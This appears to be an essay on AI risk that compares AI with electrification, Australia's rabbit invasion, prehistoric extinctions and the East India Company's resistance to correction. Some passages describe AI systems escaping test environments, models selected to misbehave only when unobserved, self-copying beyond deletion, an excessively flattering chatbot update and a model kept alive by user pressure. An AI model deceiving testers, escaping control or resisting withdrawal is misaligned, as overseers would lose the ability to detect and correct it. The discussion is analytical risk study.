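The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have been surveying Americans about generative AI since 2024. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, about 40 per cent of adults under 65 used it. By August 2025 the share was about 55 per cent. Personal computers had reached only about 20 per cent three years after IBM launched its first PC.

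Time spent is a better measure of the depth of adoption. In August 2025, Americans were using generative AI for 5.7 per cent of their working hours, up from 4.1 per cent nine months earlier. That is close to the electric motor's share of factory power in 1899. The motor's share then roughly doubled in five years. AI's share of working hours would double in a little over a year and a half if it kept growing at the 2025 pace. The comparison is rough, because it sets horsepower against hours and takes AI's growth rate from only two surveys. Still, it suggests that adoption of AI in 2025 was about as shallow as adoption of electricity in 1899, and was deepening perhaps three times as fast.

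Both camps can use these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out early on that a person who tries a chatbot once a week counts as a user, and that a PC cost far more than a chatbot subscription. Their critics reply that AI should be compared with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took only years to spread, rather than with the PC. They add that surveys of individuals miss the AI that firms build into their own software.

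Counting the hours people spend using a tool could also understate the adoption of agentic AI, because agents are useful because they can work unattended. A programmer who spends ten minutes describing a task and leaves an agent to work on it overnight adds ten minutes to the survey. Agents could therefore take over a lot of work while the hours barely changed. An equivalent of horsepower would be the share of tasks that agents carry out, or the number of systems they have permission to change.

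### The delay applied to the benefits

David explained why factories took so long to gain from electricity, but a technology's harms can arrive sooner than its gains. A motor attached to an old line shaft could electrocute someone on its first day, even though it did little for productivity.

AI agents have the same asymmetry. If an office gives an agent access to its email and files but keeps its procedures the same, it will get only a small part of the possible benefit, because those procedures assume that people do everything. But the agent can delete or leak the files on the first day. An agent might even do damage before anyone deploys it, if it escaped from its developer's test environment and reached other people's computers. This possibility counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment.

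Other harms depend on deep adoption. Firms can't lay off whole departments until they have rebuilt the work around machines, and people lose skills only after years of not using them. Institutions' slow adoption is therefore good evidence that there will be time to notice and respond to these effects. It is much weaker evidence that there will be time to respond to accidents and break-ins, which can happen even when adoption is shallow.

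Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". The office can refuse to give the agent permission to delete anything, and that refusal still holds if the agent becomes more capable. They extend the point to systems that improve themselves. The "should be" matters because external limits hold only where people keep them in place, and critics doubt that people will. Competition gives AI companies a reason to release systems that still make mistakes, and armed forces already use AI in consequential work.

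Critics also object to the step from "gradual" to "normal". They argue that a transformation can take decades and still differ in kind from every earlier one, and that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about what they are adopting. This is a fair objection to the label, but it weakens the argument about correction less, because that argument requires only that adoption be slow.

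### Which causes of delay an AI could remove

A more direct challenge to the argument from electrification is that AI could remove the causes of delay. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" that would surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and work alone on tasks for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops such systems, thinks powerful AI could arrive within one or two years, though possibly much later.

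David's causes of delay would apply less to powerful AI. Old factories were poorly suited to electric motors, but powerful AI would use the same screens, keyboards and internet connections as an employee who works from home, so a firm would not need to replace its plant. A company could also copy an AI system that had learned how to reorganise a business, whereas America had to train electrical engineers and factory architects one at a time. Electric power took decades after the first motors to become cheap, but the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply every year.

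Some causes of slow adoption would remain. Customers, workers and courts would still have to accept the new arrangements, and experiments on living things would still take as long as the biology requires. Amodei himself notes that the response time of the physical world may hold such systems back. For example, if a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, an AI that makes discovery a hundred times faster reduces the total from ten years to just over seven. Shortening it much further would require changes to the testing.

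The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the delay in adopting a technology is work that AI could do, and how much is waiting for people and physical processes. The answer surely differs between fields. In medicine, waiting accounts for most of the delay, and the trials that delay good drugs also catch bad ones. In software there is little to wait for, because a developer can install a new agent in minutes without asking anyone outside the firm. The historical lag is a reasonable guide to AI adoption in hospitals but a poor one in programming, where agents have the most freedom to act.

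David would probably have resisted treating the lag as a forecast. He had used electrification to argue that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, and U.S. productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s. But David and Wright warned in 1999 that a resemblance between two growth curves may be a coincidence and does not show that they have the same causes. They wrote that the path ahead depends on private actions and public decisions that people have yet to take.

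### Why many uses bring more surprises

Generality is the other supposed difference, but electrification is a clear precedent for it. David and Wright cite four criteria for a general-purpose technology: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, potential in many kinds of products and processes, and a strong tendency to combine with other technologies. AI appears to meet all four, but so do the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

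The class of general-purpose technologies is small, and its boundaries are vague. Published lists run from the waterwheel to the laser, and some include ways of organising work, such as mass production. David and Wright suspect that history has not been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one ends civilisation is about 4.5 per cent if the class has twenty members so far, and about 8 per cent if it has only ten.

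Generality raises the number of surprises in two ways. First, each use is another chance for a surprise, so a technology with a thousand uses will produce about a hundred times as many surprises as one with ten, if the uses are otherwise alike. Second, uses interact, and ten uses can form 45 pairs while a thousand can form almost half a million. Most pairs never interact, but no regulator could examine them all in advance to find the ones that do.

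A technology with more uses need not have a larger share of harmful ones, but the chance of at least one very bad surprise still rises. If each use independently carries a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent with ten uses and 63 per cent with a thousand.

In the past, a technology's generality slowed its adoption, because fitting a general machine to each job took skill and time. Factories, for example, needed a new layout for every kind of product. David and Wright find a "historical irony" in the personal computer, whose makers stressed that it could do anything and so left buyers with the costly work of adapting it to what they did. An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can do much of the fitting itself. Agents therefore weaken the link, seen with electricity and computers, between having many possible uses and spreading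 slowly into each one. This makes the disanalogies in generality and speed of adoption more serious together than either is alone.

### When one model serves many uses

Another weakness of the steam-powered factory bears on AI. One engine drove every machine, so a single breakdown could stop them all. Unit drive removed that weakness inside the factory, but the power grid recreated it on a larger scale. On 9 November 1965, a safety device on one transmission line near Niagara Falls tripped, other lines overloaded in turn, and some 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost power, many of them for hours. Three years later, more than eighty years after the first central power stations opened, utilities set up a council to coordinate the network's reliability.

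Many products now rely on the same few AI models, so a flaw in one model can affect all the products that use it at once. If 100 firms each have a 1 per cent chance that their AI system fails badly on a given day, there will be an average of one failure per day, whether the firms use 100 unrelated systems or the same one. With unrelated systems, even ten failures on the same day would be extremely rare. If a shared flaw causes every failure, all 100 firms will have a failure together on about one day in 100, and none will on the other days.

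Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. If *n* firms each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance in the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

For the 100 firms, the average number of failures is always one, but the variance is 0.99 when failures are independent, about 11 when the correlation is 0.1, and 99 when it is 1. A base rate is an average, so even if it transfers perfectly from past technologies to AI, it does not show that the failures will come all at once, when hospitals, banks and repair crews are least able to help one another.

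Some problems are also much easier to correct when many users share one model. Electricians had to visit each building to fix dangerous wiring. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it for everyone within days. This kind of correction works only while a company controls the copies and users accept the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, little more than a year after its release, so many people objected that the company brought it back for paying customers.

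Correlation also reduces the amount of evidence in AI's own short record. When observations share a cause, *n* of them provide only about as much information for estimating an average as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred firms that have used the same model without trouble provide about as much evidence as nine firms with unrelated systems. In partial pooling, counting each deployment of an AI agent as an independent success therefore gives the agents' own record too much weight.

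## Rabbits in Australia and the spread of humans: comparing AI with living things

People have to make every electric motor and every canister of refrigerant, so a government can cut off the supply. Living things reproduce, and because offspring differ slightly from their parents, a population can adapt to whatever is killing it. Some people who compare AI to an organism mean that software can copy itself and adapt, as a pest does. Others mean that a more intelligent species tends to displace less intelligent ones. Rabbits in Australia are a good test of the pest comparison because rabbits don't plan. The spread of humans around the world is the obvious test of the comparison with a more intelligent species.

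Settlers imported rabbits to Australia on purpose, for meat and sport, and did not foresee the consequences. In that respect rabbits are comparable to a technology, though they are not one in the ordinary sense.

### Seventy harmless years

The First Fleet, which brought British convicts to Australia in 1788, landed five domestic rabbits at Sydney. Settlers imported many more over the next seven decades. Most were tame, some with floppy ears or fancy coats, and those that got loose either died out or stayed where they were. On Christmas Day 1859, the ship *Lightning* delivered 24 rabbits to Melbourne for Thomas Austin, a landowner who wanted something to hunt. His family in England had caught some of them in the wild. Within three years Austin's rabbits numbered in the thousands, and in 1865 he reported killing 20,000 on his estate. Rabbits then spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the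 fastest colonisation by an introduced mammal on record.

In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared the DNA of 187 rabbits from Australasia, Britain, France and several domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single group that ranged over thousands of kilometres. The researchers traced this group to Austin's shipment. Four rabbits from Sydney descended mainly from domestic stock, and one from a nearby national park came from a separate British introduction, but neither lineage had spread far.

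The researchers attribute the invasion to the wild ancestry of Austin's rabbits. Sheep farming had also made the land more suitable for rabbits, and farmers had killed many of their predators. But if those changes had set off the invasion, several of the older populations should have spread at the same time. New Zealand had also had rabbits for decades, but they became pests only in the 1860s, when Austin's stock arrived.

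In 1858, an Australian with a complete record of rabbit introductions would have had seventy years of evidence that they were harmless, and Laplace's rule would have lowered the estimated risk with every new shipment. The record would have been accurate, but most of the rabbits in it were tame. Anyone who treats years of trouble-free AI models as evidence about a model trained in a new way could make the same mistake.

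### Fences and a virus

The damage from CFCs took decades to detect and trace to its cause, but farmers could see rabbits eating their pasture, so the only difficulty was stopping them. If a population left alone multiplies by *g* in a year, people must kill more than 1 − 1/*g* of it every year to make it shrink. If the population can grow fivefold, they must kill more than 80 per cent. If they shot three-quarters of the rabbits every year, their numbers would still grow by a quarter annually.

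Western Australia began building a fence in 1901 to keep rabbits out, according to the State Library of Western Australia's *The Rabbit Proof Fence*. The fence eventually stretched 1,834 kilometres from the south coast to the north-west. But rabbits had already entered the state by 1896, and by 1902 people were finding them on the far side of the fence line. The state built a second fence, 1,166 kilometres long, in 1905. By 1950 Australia had 600 million rabbits, according to *Biological control of rabbits* by CSIRO, the national science agency.

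That year CSIRO released the myxoma virus, which causes only a mild skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, and the released strain killed up to 99.8 per cent of those it infected. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, field trials in the 1930s had failed in areas too dry for the mosquitoes that carry the virus. In December 1950, after extensive inland flooding, the virus spread from the Murray Valley across south-eastern Australia in a single summer. Observers guessed that it had killed tens of millions of rabbits, and in some places they found no survivors.

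Its effect soon began to weaken. Within two years, slightly milder strains dominated in the wild, even though people were still releasing lethal ones, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. The original strain killed a rabbit in less than a fortnight, which gave mosquitoes little time to pick it up, whereas a rabbit with a milder strain stayed infectious for longer. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system cleared them quickly. For the next 30 years, the most common strains in Australia were intermediate ones that killed 70 to 95 per cent of ordinary laboratory rabbits.

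### How resistance evolves without intention

The rabbits were changing too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers infected rabbits from successive generations with the same strain, using only rabbits that had never had the disease. Over seven yearly epidemics, the death rate among these test rabbits fell from 90 per cent to 26 per cent.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen so fast. Suppose that one rabbit in a hundred has an inherited trait that gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving an epidemic, while other rabbits have a 10 per cent chance. Each epidemic multiplies the odds that a surviving rabbit has the trait by 0.5/0.1, or 5. If offspring inherit the trait reliably, then after *t* epidemics

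odds = (1/99) × 5ᵗ.

After three epidemics the odds that a rabbit has the trait are 125 to 99, so most rabbits have it. After five, about 97 per cent do. The trait spreads without any rabbit trying to resist the disease. The process requires only that individuals vary, that offspring inherit the differences, and that the control measure spares some types more often than others.

Later control measures followed a similar pattern. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined 37 infection trials covering 45 years. Resistance rose rapidly for a decade, then levelled off for ten to fifteen years. It began to rise again after the authorities introduced European rabbit fleas to spread the virus more effectively, although one scientist had calculated that the fleas would slow the evolution of resistance.

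Some strains of the virus collected in the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had, and *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* interprets their effects as an adaptation to the rabbits' growing resistance. This helped the people trying to control rabbits, but they had not planned it.

In 1996 Australia released a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. It kept rabbit numbers low for more than a decade before some populations showed signs of resistance. A new strain, which scientists identified in Australia in 2015, reduced numbers by an average of 60 per cent. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol* announced a $4 million search for further strains, because the current ones become less effective as rabbits and viruses evolve. The trade publication Sheep Central reports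 advice that Australia should ideally release a new biocontrol agent every 10 to 15 years.

Control has still done a lot of good. In the early 1990s, rabbit numbers were perhaps 5 per cent of their earlier level in farming areas and 25 per cent in the dry rangelands. But evolution has prevented eradication, and unlike the ban on CFCs, each new rabbit virus has worked for a while and then needed replacing. Resistance also has to be monitored continually, but Cooke and colleagues point out that nobody has measured resistance to myxomatosis for almost 30 years.

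### How often introduced species become pests

Austin's rabbits are famous because their introduction went so badly, so they are a poor guide to how often introductions go badly. Ecologists long relied on the "tens rule", which holds that about 10 per cent of introduced species form lasting wild populations and about 10 per cent of those become invasive, or about one in a hundred overall. Studies of vertebrates have found much higher rates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) followed with a global analysis.

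| Group | Introduced species that establish themselves | Established species that become invasive | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates moved between Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | about 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Mammals worldwide (Jeschke) | 79% | 63% | about 50% |
| Birds worldwide (Jeschke) | 50% | 34% | 17% |

The ecologists Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley studied more than 12,000 plant species. NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from a US climate adaptation centre, reports that on average 17 to 25 per cent of established species became invasive, with rates as low as 7.2 per cent on some continental mainlands and as high as 33 per cent on tropical islands. "Invasive" here means having harmful effects, while in some of the animal studies it means spreading.

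The true rates may be lower than the recorded ones because most failed introductions leave no trace, a problem that *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* raises about the tens rule. The rates also depend on whether we count species or shipments. The European rabbit in Australia counts as one introduction and one invasion if we count species, but many shipments of rabbits failed before one led to a disastrous invasion.

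A mammal's chances of invading a new region depend partly on traits that researchers can measure in advance. Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, found that mammals were more likely to establish themselves and to spread if they had more offspring, or if people introduced them in greater numbers or more often. Software is extreme in both respects, because it copies quickly and companies release it repeatedly. But the study covers only mammals, and its data don't show how far the findings extend beyond living things.

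### Removing an invader from an island

Attempts at correction also have a base rate of success. American Bird Conservancy's *New Study Shows Eradicating Invasive Species from Islands Produces Global Impact* describes a review of 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands over more than a century, of which 88 per cent succeeded. That rate is probably an overestimate, since people report failures less often and tend to choose islands where success looks likely.

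No comparable success rate exists for continents, where governments have seldom tried to remove a widespread mammal. Australia cleared rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica, and declared the island free of them in 2014. The mainland is about 60,000 times larger. To eradicate a species, people must remove animals faster than they breed, reach every breeding animal, and prevent others from arriving. The sea keeps new animals from reaching an island, but a fence across Western Australia failed to keep rabbits out.

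Delay can let a small invasion spread across a continent. According to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants invaded all of continental Europe in less than three decades. Muskrats also escaped in Britain, but the government began trapping them in the early 1930s, while they were still confined to a few areas, and eradicated them within the decade.

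### The spread of humans

Rabbits overran Australia without any foresight. Humans spread across almost the whole world using planning, tools and cooperation, and many of the animal species they met died out.

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly a third of the world's mammal species died out, by one count that excludes the smallest animals. At the usual rate in the fossil record, about one extinction per species per million years, only 4 per cent would have died out. Losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. About a fifth of the genera (groups of related species) of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms disappeared there, compared with more than 70 per cent in each of North America, South America and Australia. The very largest animals, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, fared worst.

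Researchers have argued for decades over whether hunting or climate change caused the extinctions. The last ice age was ending during part of this period, and vegetation changed in many places. But large mammals had survived earlier climate swings of this kind. Ground sloths also survived the change in climate on some Caribbean islands. They lived there for about 6,000 years longer than on the American mainland and vanished around the time people arrived.

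Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that humans triggered the extinctions in many parts of the world, through hunting and perhaps by competing with animals and altering their habitats. They thought that climate change influenced when and where species died out, and that some might have lasted longer without it. Climate was the main cause in Eurasia, and humans were almost the only cause in Australia and on most islands. In North America, humans were the main cause and climate made the losses worse.

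Hunters could have caused an extinction without intending it or even noticing it. Suppose a mammoth population can grow by at most 3 per cent a year, and hunters kill 4 per cent. The population then shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Over 30 years it falls by about a quarter, which a hunter might blame on bad luck. Over 700 years, a million mammoths would become about 900.

Most predators could not keep this up, because they starve when their prey becomes scarce, and the prey then recovers. Humans were generalists, so they could live on other animals and plants while still killing the last mammoths they came across. Generality had a different effect in the history of electricity, where more uses led to more surprises.

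The extinctions are weaker evidence for a base rate than the same number of independent events would be, because they share a cause, the arrival of the same predator. Counting continents and islands separately helps a little, but only one species has spread around the world in this way.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Software can copy itself, but evolution also requires variation and inheritance. A million exact copies of a model are like a million identical rabbits, all vulnerable to the same threat, such as a virus for the rabbits or a software update for the models. Developers introduce variation by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on selected examples, and agents may add more by leaving notes and instructions that change how later agents behave. Models also inherit traits, because developers build new models from old ones or train them on the old ones' output.

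Developers then decide which versions to keep, which makes AI more like livestock than like a wild pest. That is mostly reassuring, since the Australian rabbits that people had bred for tameness stayed near the towns. But selection can also go wrong in a laboratory. Suppose that one in a hundred faulty versions of a model misbehaves only when detection is unlikely, while the rest misbehave openly. In each round, a test removes 90 per cent of the versions that misbehave openly and 50 per cent of those that hide it, and developers build the next round from what is left. As with the rabbits, the survivors' traits become more common, and after three rounds most of the remaining faulty versions are ones that hide their misbehaviour.

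The comparison is limited because AI developers have two options that farmers did not have with wild rabbits. They can train a new model from scratch, which breaks the line of inheritance, and they can keep some tests out of the process of choosing between versions. But the danger does not depend on a model wanting to deceive.

Customers also take part in the selection. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because customers objected to its removal. A trait that people liked made the model harder to withdraw, even though the model had done nothing to protect itself. This is one case, and a company that considered the model dangerous could have refused.

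Large AI models also depend on data centres, which need specialised chips, a lot of electricity and somebody to pay for both, whereas a rabbit needs only grass. While a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can reach every copy, as people can reach every rabbit on a small island. Once anyone can download the model, the conditions for eradication are much harder to meet, because people can't find every copy and a single surviving one can restart the rest. If a program could make a thousand copies of itself in a day, people would have to delete more than 99.9 per cent of them every day to reduce their number. In practice, the supply of suitable computers would limit the growth, as pasture limits rabbits, and a stored copy does nothing until somebody or something runs it.

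Another difference is that AI did not evolve to compete. All of a rabbit's ancestors survived long enough to breed, so it is no surprise that rabbits flee from danger and reproduce whenever they can. AI models have no such ancestry, and there is no reason to assume that they have a general drive to survive or multiply. Some researchers reply that training an agent to finish tasks could have a similar result, because an agent can't finish a task once it is switched off. Finding out whether agents behave this way requires experiments on agents, since the question can't be settled from the history of animals.

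The human case fits less well in one important respect: developers can design AI systems, test them beforehand and decide which ones will have successors, though imperfectly, while mammoths had no such control over the people who hunted them. The extinctions still show that a more capable species can destroy others without hostility, as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. But forecasters who use such extinctions to calculate AI risk also have to assume that people will be about as unable to correct AI as mammoths were to correct people.

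### Barnett's objections to animal and alien analogies

In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected to most analogies for AI risk. One came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had likened building AI to inviting a superior alien species to serve us. Another was relayed by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, and compared it to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett thought such analogies give the impression of a worked-out model of how AI behaves when no such model exists.

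He also thought that people choose these analogies selectively. Comparing AI with a chimpanzee is enough to show that an AI could turn on its makers. But to show that this is likely, the speaker needs a reason for choosing a chimpanzee over a golden retriever, and Barnett could not see one. He made a similar complaint about comparing the training of AI with human evolution, when one could equally compare it with how a person learns during a lifetime.

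He thought it more plausible that AI systems would enter a society that had shaped them for its own purposes. They would learn from human writing, share many human concepts, and do jobs designed for people. Customers would prefer systems they could trust, progress would be gradual, and oversight would increase as AI's effects grew.

Critics replied that this picture also rests on intuition. Barnett had called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but without a detailed model there is no obvious way to tell which extrapolation is straightforward. An analogy at least shows the reasoning, so others can say where they think it fails. Another reply was that most people need something concrete to think with, and that people should answer a one-sided comparison with a rival one and explain which fits better. Defenders of the chimpanzee analogy added that it corrects the common assumption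 that treating an AI well, like a child, is enough to make it good. Barnett accepted that appearances can deceive but saw no strong evidence that they do in this case.

The critics are right that nobody can discuss future systems without some comparison, but Barnett's point about selection still holds. It most weakens the comparison with aliens. No one has ever observed an extraterrestrial species arriving anywhere, so that comparison can't supply a base rate.

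Barnett did allow for analogies as examples in a reference class, provided that people search for all the relevant cases and not just those that suit them. By that standard, a class that includes Australia's rabbits should also include its wheat, sheep and cattle. These introduced species have changed the land enormously, but farmers still decide where they live and which of them breed. Adding them would lower the share of introductions that escaped control. It would also divide the class by a feature that matters for AI, which is whether people still control reproduction after the introduction. Developers keep that control over a model that runs only on their own computers, as farmers do over sheep. They would lose it over a model that could obtain computers and copy itself without permission, which would be more like Austin's rabbits.

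## The East India Company: comparing AI with institutions

Unlike rabbits, institutions can bribe the people who are supposed to control them. People also create institutions on purpose, give them a goal and write rules to hold them to it, much as developers do with AI agents. The English East India Company, a well-documented example of an institution outgrowing its rules, started as a trading firm and ended up governing most of India.

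### From a trading charter to the taxes of Bengal

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. The Company's charter also gave it the right to mint coins, hold courts in its settlements and wage war (Robins 2012, *The Corporation That Changed the World*). The Crown could stop the Company by letting its charter expire, usually after twenty years, or by revoking it early if the Company broke its terms.

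The Company's goal was profit for its shareholders, who elected 24 directors every year. The directors sent orders from London that could specify the thread, weave and stiffness of a cloth. They paid their staff in Asia barely enough to live on, but let them trade within Asia for their own profit. More than half of the employees who went there died in service, so staff had good reason to get rich quickly and leave.

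Sir Josiah Child, who ran the Company for much of the 1680s, wanted it to become a military power. In 1686 he approved an expedition of ten ships and six companies of infantry against the Mughal Empire, which then dominated India. The Mughals besieged Bombay and restored the Company's trading rights only in return for a fine.

By the 1750s the Mughal empire had broken up into competing states. At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company troops against some 50,000 under the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. Clive had secretly won over one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his men and afterwards took the throne. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions.

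The Company had tried to become a territorial power seventy years earlier, but its war against a much stronger opponent, the Mughals, ended in humiliation. In 1700 its ambitions would therefore have looked harmless. A failed attempt is good evidence of what an agent will try, but not of what will happen once the agent is stronger or its surroundings are weaker.

Writers disagree about how far the conquest was a surprise. Writers in an imperial tradition held that Britain acquired India by accident, but Robins objects that Clive's actions fitted long-standing instructions to secure the Company's possessions. The directors were still uneasy, and told Clive that he was "so thoroughly possessed with military ideas as to forget your employers are merchants". Nobody who drew up the trading charter in 1600 could have expected the Company to tax some 30 million people.

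### The famine of 1769–70

In 1764 the Company shipped £345,000 worth of silver to Bengal to pay for cloth. By 1766 it had stopped shipping silver, because its new tax rights let it buy the cloth with Bengal's own taxes. Tax collections rose from £606,000 in the year before the takeover to £2.5 million two years later.

In August 1769 the monsoon rains failed. Mughal rulers had usually responded to famine by banning food exports, controlling prices, cutting taxes and handing out food. The Company kept collecting taxes and raised the rate, while many of its employees bought up rice to resell. One rupee bought about 240 pounds of rice when the famine began and about six pounds in June 1770. The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5 per cent of its annual revenue from Bengal.

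Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal soon afterwards, estimated that 10 million people had died. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at 1.2 million. Robins regards the disaster as man-made, since the drought could have passed without great loss of life.

Adam Smith, who was writing *The Wealth of Nations* at the time, blamed the Company's design more than the character of its staff, so on his view replacing a few wicked officials would have changed little. He thought that men who meant to make a fortune and go home would be "perfectly indifferent" if an earthquake swallowed the country after they had left.

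### How the Company resisted correction

The Company's most direct defence was money. After the revolution of 1688, its rivals persuaded the House of Commons to vote to dissolve it. King William III had the power to shut the Company down, but in October 1693, while Parliament was in recess, he granted it a new charter. Investigators later found that the Company had spent £80,468 that year on winning the charter, and that £10,000 had gone to the king as a customary "gift". When Parliament began to impeach one of William's chief ministers for taking a bribe, a key witness fled and the king ended the session.

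From 1767 the government had a stake in the Company's income, taking £400,000 a year, which helped pay off its war debts. Many legislators had a personal stake too. According to the World History Encyclopedia, 23 per cent of members of Parliament in the 1770s owned shares in the Company or worked for it. When a parliamentary committee concluded in 1773 that Clive had acquired his fortune illegally, his allies amended the motion against him until it was harmless, and the House then praised his "great and meritorious service".

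Distance made it hard for the directors in London to control their staff in India. News of Plassey and news of the tax rights each took about eight months to reach London, so a reply might arrive well over a year after the event. In 1764 the shareholders banned employees from accepting presents. The following February, officials in Calcutta collected £114,000 in gifts from a new nawab. Clive also set up a private monopoly in salt, betel nut and tobacco for senior staff. The directors forbade it in 1766, but the staff did not close it until September 1768.

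The directors relied for information on the people they were supposed to supervise, and they withheld information from shareholders. In August 1772 they secretly told the government that the Company needed at least £1 million to survive. Shareholders learned of the crisis only when the news leaked a month later.

The public learned about conditions in Bengal largely because individuals spoke out. An eyewitness who signed himself "J.C." described the famine and the hoarding in the *Gentleman's Magazine* in 1771. In January 1772 William Bolts, a former employee whom the Company had expelled from Bengal, published a book attacking its rule.

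Some of the resistance was against the Company's own reformers. When George Pigot, the governor of Madras, tried to stop a group of British creditors from taking the revenues of a neighbouring state, most of his council turned against him and had him arrested. He died in captivity in 1777, and the council members' only punishment was a £1,000 fine.

### What finally ended Company rule

Parliament first gained real control over the Company in 1773, because the Company was bankrupt and needed a loan. The UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* covers the early reforms, and its *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* covers the later ones.

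| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent £1.4 million, created a governor-general and council, and gave ministers access to letters from India | Its territory and its trade monopoly |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, with six government appointees, to direct policy | The administration of India and its army |
| 1813 | Ended the monopoly of trade with India and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | The monopoly of the China tea trade |
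| 1833 | Ended the tea monopoly and gave the Board full authority | The administration of India and its army |
| 1858 | Transferred the territory and the army to the Crown | A legal existence, until 1874 |

The 1773 Act also tried to calm shareholder politics by raising the holding needed for a vote from £500 to £1,000, which disenfranchised more than half of the shareholders. Robins thinks this made matters worse, because a few rich men returning from India could now take over more easily. The Act of 1784 condemned schemes of conquest, but governors-general continued them. The Company's army reached 250,000 men early in the nineteenth century, according to the Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money*. By 1856 the Company and its local allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas.

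In 1857 Indian soldiers in that army rebelled after hearing that their new cartridges, which they had to bite open, were greased with the fat of animals that their religions forbade them to eat or harm. The revolt spread, the army put it down with great brutality, and the next year Parliament took over the government of India. This correction came 93 years after the Company gained its tax rights, whereas the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning about CFCs. It was a correction mainly from London's point of view. Indians went from rule by a company to rule by the British state, which lasted until 1947, and Bengal suffered another terrible famine in 1943.

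One part of the original design, the charter's recurring expiry, did help because it gave Parliament regular chances to take away some of the Company's privileges without first proving a crime. A licence for an AI system that lapsed unless regulators renewed it would work similarly, provided the regulators did not come to depend on the revenue.

### The argument from corporations

The East India Company was more powerful than any individual, pursued a goal that often conflicted with human welfare, and did enormous damage. But neither it nor any other corporation or state has destroyed humanity. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, used this to object to the usual case for AI catastrophe.

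Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarises the argument for existential risk from AI in three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Those goals will probably be very bad for humans, because good goals are hard to specify and hard to instil. Such systems could take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating resources. Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that nearly all of the argument still applies. Since few people expect corporations to end the world, she concludes that the argument as it stands proves too much.

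Anyone making the argument therefore has to say which difference between AI and corporations makes AI more dangerous. Grace suggests a few candidates: corporations consist of humans and "can be somewhat reined in", they may not be smart enough, or they may not be coherent enough. The comparison does not show that AI is safe, and Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

The large number of corporations that have not ended civilisation is weaker evidence about agentic AI than it seems. If a million corporations have existed and none has ended civilisation, Laplace's rule puts the risk from the next one at about one in a million. But all of them relied on people. If that reliance kept them in check, the millionth case adds almost nothing to the evidence about an organisation that can do without people, just as decades of tame rabbits in Australia were little guide to wild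 ones. The count also leaves out severity, because it includes the Company only as a case in which civilisation survived.

Grace describes coherence as a range from a thermostat, through people, to an ideal "utility maximiser" that always takes whatever action best serves a fixed goal. She points out that a system can reliably push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. The Company was somewhere in the middle. It pursued revenue for two and a half centuries, although its entire staff was replaced several times over. But its shareholders voted themselves dividends that it couldn't afford, and by 1770–71 it was spending 50 per cent more in Bengal than it took in.

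This incoherence limited the Company's power, since it led to the bankruptcy that allowed Parliament to intervene, but the Company still caused harm. Employees who hoarded rice were starving the people whose taxes paid for the Company's trade, which a more coherent organisation would have tried to prevent. A lack of coherence is therefore a reason to expect fewer successful takeovers by AI agents, but not necessarily less harm.

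### People who can refuse, leak or quit

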